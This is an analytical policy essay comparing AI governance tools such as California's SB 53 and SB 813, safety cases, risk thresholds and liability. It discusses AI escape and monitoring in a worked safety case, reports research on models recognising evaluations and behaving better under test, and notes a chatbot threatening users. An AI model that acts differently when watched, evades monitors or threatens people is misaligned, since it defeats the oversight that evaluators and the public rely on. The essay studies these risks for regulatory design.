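SB 53 would not have prevented the changes by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic made its change after the law took effect, and the law required only publication and a justification. OpenAI's clause is harder to address because a company that used it would still be following its framework. An Illinois audit would not solve this either, since the auditor checks compliance with the framework and the law, and neither sets a level of safety the company must reach.

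ARI wants the government to set binding standards, test models before release and have a clear procedure for blocking dangerous ones. It also wants the government to do the checking at first because a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist. If ARI is right about the market, Illinois may struggle to find enough qualified auditors by 2028.

The reply is that nobody yet knows enough to write good binding standards. Singer and colleagues call the approach behind SB 53 "trust but verify". The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check what the companies say, and legislators use the findings to write better rules. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, obtain enough information about serious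 incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Disclosure produces useful evidence. The Midas Project could compare GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's rules only because OpenAI had published both the rules and its assessment of the model. So far, though, California has mostly trusted developers' disclosures rather than verifying them. SB 53 does not require audits or give the state routine access to models, and the documents it makes public may contain redactions. Illinois and the EU have done more to verify disclosures, although the Illinois audits have not started.

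A paradigm shift would make some of the accumulated evidence obsolete. Five years of test results from language models might be of little use in assessing a system that learned differently. The ability to check companies' claims would last longer, because officials who had learned to question a company's risk assessment and auditors who had secure access to its records could start work on the new system at once. This favours building that ability early, while developers still use a technology that outsiders partly understand.

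## Standards that set a result and leave the method open

Unlike SB 53 and the similar state laws, an outcome-based standard limits how much risk may remain. The usual example is a limit on exhaust emissions. A carmaker may change the engine, fit a filter or make the car lighter, as long as the car stays under the limit.

### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they affect. A prescriptive rule ("technology-based" in the paper) specifies the equipment or steps a company must use. A management-based rule affects planning. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points where they can control contamination, set their own limits there and keep records. An outcome-based rule ("performance-based" in the paper) applies to what the company's work does to other people.

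| Kind of rule | Example for AI | After a change in design |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Check the model's chain of thought for signs of deception | Companies may be unable to comply |
| Management-based | Write a safety framework and follow it | Companies must rewrite the framework |
| Outcome-based | Keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below a set level | Companies must find new evidence that they comply |

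A standard that sets a result can be hard to distinguish from one that prescribes a method. The Mercatus Center quotes an American court's remark that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights.

Outcome-based standards seem to depend least on AI architecture because they need not mention models, weights or compute. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests requiring that an AI model give terrorists no more help with a biological weapon than they could get without AI, or that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. Both rules would make sense for a system that nobody has invented yet. By contrast, a 2024 Chinese draft standard required generative models to correctly answer a certain share of questions from a standard question bank, which would mean little for a system that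 did not answer questions.

But Coglianese and Lazer's analysis favours management-based rules for general-purpose AI. They argue that outcome-based rules work when a government can measure the result at reasonable cost, and that prescriptive rules work when companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. They recommend management-based rules when neither is true. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI. They accept performance tests for narrow uses, such as an AI braking system that can take the same test as any other brakes, but think general-purpose models have too many uses for a uniform test.

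### Limits on risk

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for a typical person living nearby. Nobody could observe such a small effect, so the agency also uses a more practical target, that a reactor's core should be seriously damaged no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. This record shows how long even a relatively loose target takes to check, though it is not a fair test of the American target because the reactors had different designs and regulators.

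Aviation has a much stricter target. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance takes to mean less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), considers it intolerable for an industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at about the same number of casualties, but the law sets no maximum probability.

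*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses similar limits for AI. A risk threshold might be that a system must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Capability thresholds are based on what a system can do, like the danger levels in companies' own safety frameworks. Risk thresholds are closer to what the public cares about, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. This is sensible for now, but it makes the rule more dependent on architecture, because developers designed today's capability tests for today's models.

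Negligence law already imposes a general duty of reasonable care, which is more flexible still and applies to any technology. This duty isn't strictly an outcome-based standard, since a company that takes reasonable care complies even if it causes harm. It also gives companies little advance guidance on what they must do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier AI, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more.

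### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For a large number of trials, it is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a risk is below one in a million per system-year, a company would therefore need about three million system-years without a failure. If one failure occurred, it would need about 4.7 million.

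Running many copies of an AI system at once provides less evidence than the total running time suggests. A million copies would accumulate three million system-years in three years, but they would not be independent trials, because they would share the same flaws and might all fail in the same unusual circumstances. The public would also bear the risk while the company gathered its evidence. A company that replaced its model every few months would have to start again each time, unless it could show that the new model was similar enough to the old one.

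Aviation engineers get round this problem by calculating the overall risk from the risks of the parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Engineers can test each part far more easily than all of them together, but the calculated risk depends on their assumptions. Boeing classed a false activation of the 737 MAX's software in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the fault. That classification allowed a design that relied on a single sensor.

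Aviation regulators require developers to specify, review and test software more rigorously when an error would be more dangerous, but they do not usually ask for a numerical failure rate. For the most critical software, developers must be able to trace the code back to written requirements. So even aviation's outcome-based standard depends partly on rules about method, and those rules suit hand-written code better than a neural network's weights.

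Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and finds no agreed way to measure two of its main risks, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) argues that performance-based regulation could lead to catastrophe because it gives companies freedom when there are no accepted standards for checking the results. This is a good argument against relying on a risk limit alone, but a weaker one for prescribing methods, because regulators who cannot measure safety will also struggle to tell which methods produce it.

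### Safety cases

The leading answer to the measurement problem is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for advanced AI. Because the developer has to make the argument, the regulator does not need to know in advance what evidence a new architecture will require.

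In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument a developer could make: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The inability argument is the simplest, but it stops working once systems become capable enough.

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a coding agent for six months, and the law allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe in that time. A very short safety case based on outside controls might go as follows:

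1. The agent will work only on the company's own computers.
2. It could cause a catastrophe only by escaping from them.
3. Tests and training records suggest that there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that it will seriously try to escape.
4. Testers told a copy of the agent to escape 300 times, and a monitoring program caught it every time. By the 3/*n* rule, the program probably misses fewer than 1 attempt in 100.
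5. Security tests suggest that the company's network barriers would fail to stop at most 1 in 10 of the attempts that the program missed.
6. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore at most 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000.

Breaking the risk down like this makes some of it testable, because testing takes 300 trials instead of an impractical three million system-years. It also shows critics which assumptions and judgements to question. If an agent clever enough to evade the monitor could always get past the network barriers too, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. The estimate in step 3 is largely a matter of judgement, and step 4 assumes that the copy tried as hard as the real agent would.

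A change in AI design would not affect the limit or the general form of the argument, but it could remove much of the evidence, including step 4 if the monitoring program relied on the agent's chain of thought.

Safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is safe, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

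A regulator could reduce this bias by paying a second team to write the case against the system. That would not help with dangers that neither team had imagined, and such dangers are more likely with a new kind of AI than with an established aeroplane design.

### Products that recognise the test

Companies can also pass the test for an outcome without achieving the outcome. The US government alleged that about 499,000 Volkswagen and Audi diesel cars sold in the United States had software that evaded the limits on nitrogen oxides, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Coalition Comments on In re Volkswagen Clean Diesel Marketing* (2016). The software apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times as much pollution as people expected given the legal limits.

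Regulators discovered this only after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road, as Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Regulators had some reason to be suspicious, because in the 1990s makers of truck engines passed a similar laboratory test with engines that allegedly changed their settings after some time on the road. Those companies agreed to pay $83 million to settle, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

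A badly chosen test can do harm even if nobody cheats. The first American safety standard for airbags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Airbags that met the standard protected many people but killed some children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents.

An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. When a test record was compared with a real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and human judges scored 92%. Later that year, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated safety audit. When researchers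 suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests, so its good results may have depended partly on recognising the tests.

American law already banned "defeat devices" in cars, so Volkswagen's software was illegal. A similar ban for AI would cover a company that deliberately trained its model to recognise tests, but probably not one whose model had learned to do so by itself. Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks. They can also check whether a model behaves the same way in ordinary use, roughly as the researcher did by taking the Volkswagens onto the road. Checking ordinary use works for common faults, but nobody can safely let a model attempt a real catastrophe to see what it would do.

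### Independent verifiers and SB 813

A government may not have enough experts to judge safety cases or design tests that are hard to game. To address this, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that the government set the outcomes and let licensed private regulators compete to turn them into technical requirements. Every AI developer covered by the scheme would have to sign up with a private regulator. A regulator whose methods did not achieve the outcomes could lose its licence. Hadfield hopes that competition would attract investment in the science of testing AI, much of which does not yet exist.

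California has adopted a much weaker version of this idea. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes these provisions:

- The definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and has no compute threshold.
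- No developer has to hire a verifier.
- Developers can pay verifiers for assessments, but the payment cannot depend on the result.
- If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it passed through an audit under the standards is relevant but not conclusive.

SB 813 therefore depends very little on architecture, but it also does not set an outcome. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, whereas Hadfield would have the government decide how much risk is acceptable. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed mandatory independent testing and baseline standards set by the state.

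The first version of the bill would have protected developers from most lawsuits over injuries and property damage if a private body had certified their AI. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and certifiers would have audited their own independence. This would have been a bad deal for the public after a paradigm shift in AI, because people would have given up the right to sue, which works for any kind of AI, in return for certificates based on tests that might no longer work. The final law does not include this immunity.

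A later version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover every use of AI. The final law instead requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A software trade group still opposed SB 813 and a companion law on registering auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), because it feared California would set separate rules while national and international standards were being developed.

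A common worry is that private verifiers will be lenient with the companies that pay them, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. Hadfield replies that a verifier would lose all its business if it lost its licence, that its competitors would have reason to expose it, and that industry can capture public regulators too.

This reply is persuasive when the government can observe the results. If one verifier approved self-driving cars that crashed more often than others, officials could notice fairly soon. But a verifier that was careless about catastrophic risks might keep a perfect record for decades, for the same reason that a dangerous AI system might. To detect this, officials would have to examine the verifier's methods, which requires much of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to provide.

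Good governance could reduce the risk of capture. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a single industry body under government supervision, whose board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no developer had much financial influence over it. But the charge would raise less money if a new architecture needed far less computing power.

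### Proving safety in the five test cases

A risk limit could apply to a small team with a cheap system from its first day. But the team might not be able to afford a safety case, and requiring one from everyone would burden the developers of thousands of harmless products. Legislators would still need a rule for deciding which developers had to prove they were within the limit.

An outcome-based standard suits a system that keeps learning after release better than a single pre-release test does, because the standard's limit still applies after release. But the evidence that the system meets the limit would go out of date as the system changed. The developer's safety case could specify when it expired, for instance if the system's score on a test of hacking ability rose above a set level. The developer would then have to pause the system's learning or write a new safety case.

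For a group of small models, the limit would have to apply to the group as a whole. If each of 300 models carried an independent risk of one in a million a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 3,300 a year, not counting dangers that arise only when the models work together. If several companies supplied the models, the law would have to make one of them responsible for the total risk.

An unreadable system would be harder to test because researchers often learn from a model's chain of thought that it has recognised a test. Without that evidence, they would have less reason to trust good results. The developer could rely more on controls that do not require understanding the system, such as limiting which computers it can reach, but these would also make it less useful.

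A limit on risk to the public could cover a company's internal systems even if the company sold nothing. Thomas's proposed body would require models to pass safety evaluations even if only their developers used them. SB 813 also allows verifiers to assess internal systems, but only if the company chooses to hire a verifier.

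## The case for these tools as a robust policy core

None of the six tools works well in all five test cases, and nobody knows which of those cases will arise. Those who favour the tools can argue that they would do some good in nearly any future, so governments could adopt them now without first agreeing on how AI will develop. Supporters rarely need to claim that the tools are the best response to any one future.

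### Robustness and regret

Planners face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or how their actions would turn out. They may then prefer a robust policy, which works acceptably well across many plausible futures, to the policy that would be best under a single forecast.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND researchers tested a Southern California water agency's 25-year plan under 200 sets of assumptions about factors such as rainfall and the price of imported water. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The researchers then kept the same near-term actions but added a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand and correct course if the gap exceeded a preset size. With this change,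 costs ran that high in only about 30 of the 200 sets.

One measure of robustness is regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy would have had in that future. Planners can calculate each policy's largest regret and choose the policy with the smallest one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies this way across 100 combinations of model structures and parameter values.

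An invented example shows how the method could apply to AI. In future A, developers keep improving AI by scaling up today's methods. In B and C, a new architecture replaces those methods. Small accidents give warning of its dangers in B, but there is no warning in C. A government can choose rules triggered by training compute, the six tools without a compute trigger, or a requirement that companies get approval before they develop frontier AI. The table gives each policy's benefit in arbitrary units, with its regret in brackets.

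| Policy | A | B | C | Largest regret over A and B | Largest regret over A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-triggered rules | 8 (0) | 2 (4) | 0 (5) | 4 | 5 |
| Architecture-agnostic core | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 1 (4) | 2 | 4 |
| Government approval | 5 (3) | 5 (1) | 5 (0) | 3 | 3 |

A planner who considers only A and B should choose the core, but one who also considers C should choose government approval. The two planners agree about every number in the table and disagree only about whether C is realistic enough to include.

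Something similar happened in 2007, when Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed this conclusion.

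Probabilities could settle the choice in the table. The core provides one unit more than approval in A and B but four fewer in C, so it does better on average if the chance of C is below 20%. But *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that forecasters have neither similar past events nor precise models on which to base a probability of AI catastrophe, and that their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

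They are probably right about the estimates. But a planner who refuses to estimate still has to decide whether to include C, and leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Including it can give it too much weight, because the smallest-regret rule doesn't account for how unlikely C might be.

### The optimistic argument and its supporters

The argument for adopting the core now has four premises:

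1. The tools do not refer to how AI works, so they will still apply after a paradigm shift.
2. They help in most plausible futures.
3. They are cheap and easy to revise, so adopting them too early costs little.
4. They produce evidence that governments can use to write later rules.

The premise about evidence responds to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Some rules might avoid the dilemma because their main purpose is to gather information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

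Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding of AI can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. They list 15 objectives, including risk assessments, monitoring reports, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, that governments could pursue without knowing which risks are most serious.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* relies on much the same idea. It presents its principles as a package and recommends transparency, access for outside researchers and adverse event reporting partly because they would generate evidence for later policy. However, it deals with foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a lot of data and computation to build, so it doesn't claim that its proposals would suit every architecture.

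In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative. Even so, they want governments to prefer policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Their "no regret" policies include transparency requirements, adverse event reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out liability. They think it suits AI better than ex ante approaches do, but worry that causes will be hard to prove and that lawsuits will discourage innovation.

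In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. These three expect something very different, and had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Both groups supported transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

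This is better evidence of robustness than the agreement CSIS found among nine regulatory frameworks, because these signatories started as opponents, while many of the people behind the frameworks had worked together. But the signatories agreed only that the measures would help. The *AI 2027* group thinks it will be extremely important to solve alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values, before AI can do virtually everything that top humans can. They expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes increasingly superhuman.

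They also expect this fairly soon. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin a self-reinforcing loop of improvement within two to ten years. Anyone who finds that plausible has a reason to include something like future C. They could still support the policy core while thinking it far from enough.

### Do the premises hold?

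The laws that contain these tools often depend on AI design, even though the tools' content largely does not. Casper and colleagues defend compute and cost thresholds for process rules by arguing that, at worst, some companies will have to do unnecessary paperwork. This is a good reply to the complaint that a threshold covers too many developers, but after a paradigm shift the bigger problem could be that it covers too few. Their 15 objectives also include having developers document their compute use, which might reveal little about a new kind of AI. In the invented example, the current state laws would fall between the compute-triggered rules and the core.

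The premise that the tools help in most futures is plausible, but it doesn't show that they are the best policy in each one. Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy "no regret" if it would help whatever happens. In decision theory, a policy has no regret only if nothing else would have done better. The core provides some benefit in all three futures in the table, but it has a regret of four in C. The difference matters most if governments lack the money, time or political support to adopt more than one policy. Otherwise they could adopt the core and require approval as well.

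The premise that these tools are cheap is reasonable for disclosure and reporting, but much weaker for liability and outcome-based standards. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most burdensome measures on their list, such as risk assessments. Whistleblower protection costs a well-run company very little. But strict liability could be very expensive, as could a safety case showing that the risk of catastrophe is below a set limit.

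Companies also fear that information from process rules will lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter regulation was needed. They are right that it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses. But by replying this way, they concede that the tools could eventually cost much more than the initial paperwork.

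How easily governments could revise the tools is also unclear. The water agency's plan improved so much because the agency would check a particular measure at fixed times and act if it passed a preset level. SB 53 requires officials to review its definitions every year, but no finding automatically changes them. A closer equivalent to the water agency's plan might automatically lower the compute threshold whenever independent tests showed that a model below it matched the leading models.

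Even frequent updates to a compute threshold may not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if other methods accounted for more of the progress in AI, training compute would become a worse guide to danger, however expertly a regulator adjusted the threshold. The regulator would then need the power to replace the measure as well as change the number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends planning for both.

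The history of the internet suggests that early choices can be hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how the internet's first designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1976 researchers were already warning that most operating systems were difficult to secure. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that got into 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers mostly dealt with individual incidents instead of the underlying weaknesses, which remained as the network became commercial. This is a good argument for acting early, but it also casts doubt on whether governments can easily correct a badly designed first version of a policy.

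The claim that the tools produce evidence has some support. Singer and colleagues say that in the year after SB 53 passed, risks from frontier AI that had been hypothetical became documented concerns. But SB 53 was only partly responsible. For example, the public learned about the Hugging Face breach from voluntary disclosures. Better reporting laws could produce such evidence routinely, but the current ones have not yet done so.

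Companies may also keep the most useful evidence to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report on what went wrong. In a more serious case from the energy industry, ExxonMobil publicly stressed how uncertain climate science was, although between 63% and 83% of its own scientists' projections of global warming proved accurate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from such cases that governments need independent checks as well as disclosure.

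Even honest evidence can mislead people if a system works well until it fails badly. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. In future C, developers might file years of accurate, reassuring reports before a catastrophe, and governments would have little reason to strengthen the rules.

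### How the tools support and hinder one another

The tools can do more together than separately, because one can work where another fails. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer reports a dangerous event, a 20% chance that a victim does and a 10% chance that an employee does. If these chances are independent, the probability that the authorities hear about the event is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%

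which is considerably better than relying on the developer alone.

One tool can also produce evidence for another. Someone who sues an AI company for negligence can use the company's incident reports to show that it knew about a danger, and its safety framework to show what it had promised to do. Casper and colleagues argue that companies will take more care if courts and the public can examine their records. They suggest that courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a company that did much less than the others would have to explain why. When they surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025, none had expressly given courts this power.

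Lawsuits can uncover information too. American tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful, even though their own research confirmed it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, litigation eventually exposed this, and in 1998 the four largest companies reached a settlement that cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But the settlement came more than 40 years after strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. Earlier disclosure might have saved many lives and spared the companies some of the lawsuits. According to the report, AI developers with good, independently verified safety practices could likewise reduce their legal exposure by publishing them.

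Liability can also discourage companies from keeping records. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, as a case in which a company's internal communications about risk helped its opponents. Stricter liability could therefore lead AI companies to put fewer warnings in writing, where regulators, auditors or their own safety staff could find them.

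In the earlier example, suppose that fear of lawsuits halved the chance that the developer would report the event, to 15%. The chance that the authorities heard about it would fall from 50% to 39%. If the prospect of damages also raised the chance that the victim would report it to 35%, the total would return to about 50%. Nobody has measured these effects for AI, so it is unclear whether liability would give the authorities more or less information overall.

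Mandatory documentation eases the conflict because a company that keeps no records is then breaking the law. It works best for things a law can list in advance, such as test results and known incidents, and less well for an engineer's suspicion that a new model is behaving oddly, which could be the most valuable warning after a change in architecture. Protecting those who promptly report near misses from penalties, as American aviation does, would help with some of these cases.

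### Shared points of failure

The most serious weakness in the optimistic argument is that the tools could all fail at once, because most of them need an identifiable developer, detectable harm, and working courts or agencies.

| Tool | Identifiable developer | Detectable harm | Working public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Yes, with enough money to pay | Yes | Courts |
| Incident reporting | Yes, unless victims report | Yes, or a near miss | An agency that understands the reports |
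| Post-market monitoring | Yes | Yes, or worrying changes in behaviour | A regulator that can order corrections |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, as the employer | No, but an insider must see the danger | Courts, and officials who act on warnings |
| Safety frameworks | Yes | No | Someone to enforce them |
| Outcome-based standards | Yes | No, but someone must be able to estimate the risk | A regulator that can judge the evidence |

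If each of the six tools had a 30% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that all six failed would be 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. But if all six also relied on one condition that had a 10% chance of going unmet, the chance that all six failed would be just over 10%. Adding a seventh tool that relied on the same condition would barely reduce that chance.

The first condition would not hold if an anonymous group published the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody would know whom to sue, which company had to report or whose employees needed protection. The second would not hold in future C, where the first detectable harm might be the catastrophe itself. An insider's warning or a good safety case might still help there, but only if somebody recognised the danger.

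The need for working institutions may be the most immediate problem, at least in the United States. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) notes that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* adds that many AI policies depend on a cooperative executive branch. It recommends designing laws to withstand the loss of that cooperation, as aeroplanes are designed to land after losing an engine. For example, Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it independent technical advice until 1995, and fund technical help for state attorneys general.

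By this standard, private lawsuits are among the more robust tools, because an injured person can sue without an agency's permission. SB 53's duties on developers are less robust, because only California's Attorney General can seek penalties for violations.

Some additions to the core would depend less on any of the three conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend investing in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and hospitals, schools and power grids could get help finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. These defences would work even against an attacker whose AI came from an unknown developer. They would still need public money and organisation, and they would do little against dangers nobody had thought to prepare for.

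Planning for emergencies could help with some of those. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies tell a public registry what they would do in a range of scenarios. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts in these plans before a crisis. Companies have little reason to take part voluntarily, because they would bear much of the cost while everyone shared the benefit.

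Government approval also has a shared point of failure, since officials must be able to find everyone who needs approval. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policies to keep powerful AI in few hands could collapse after a single breakthrough that made training cheaper. The invented table may therefore overstate approval's benefit by setting it at five in every future. If small teams could evade approval and its benefit in C fell to two, the core would again have the lowest maximum regret across the three futures, at two against three for approval. The core would also win by the same margin if approval kept its full benefit but investment in resilience raised the core's benefit in C from one to three.

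## Whether these tools act too late for irreversible catastrophe

In the invented example, the six tools did worst in the future where a new kind of AI causes a catastrophe and no small accident comes first. Some critics think governments should plan mainly for that future. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some AI catastrophes would be irreversible, because society could not recover and apply the lesson.
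2. Liability, incident reporting and similar tools compensate victims or inform regulators only after harm has occurred.
3. No smaller harm has to come first, and one that does may not teach enough.
4. So these tools cannot be the main protection against an irreversible catastrophe.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates disasters that humanity can endure, such as a conventional world war, from those that would wipe it out or permanently ruin its potential. For the second group, Bostrom calls the approach of seeing what happens and learning from experience "unworkable". Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to settle the question by calculation, because nobody would have survived a test that confirmed the fear. They could do this because they understood the physics fairly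 well, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI that far surpasses humans. They argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair.

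The first premise covers only extreme cases, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. The state laws' threshold for catastrophic risk is far below the scale of disasters that societies have survived and learned from. Most of the events those laws are meant to prevent would be terrible but endurable in Bostrom's sense, so the objection does not apply to them. Doubts about how likely the extreme cases are do not refute the premise, which requires only that they be possible.

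### Effects before anyone is hurt

The second premise is only partly true. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to take care beforehand, although a company that could not pay the full damages has too little reason. If an irreversible catastrophe leaves no courts, even a rich company pays nothing, so liability can deter such a catastrophe only through lawsuits over smaller harms. Weil's proposal for punitive damages takes this approach, but American courts would probably not allow damages as large as it requires.

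Disclosure and whistleblowing do better because they can work before anyone is harmed. A large frontier developer has to publish its safety framework and assess its models whether or not anything has gone wrong, and an engineer can report a failed safety test before the model is released.

But the state may have no power to intervene after it hears from the engineer. Most of the six tools can deter or embarrass a developer before harm occurs, but they cannot stop one that is determined to go ahead. An outcome-based standard could stop it if the developer had to prove that it met the limit before starting, which would make the standard a form of government approval.

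### What a warning shot teaches

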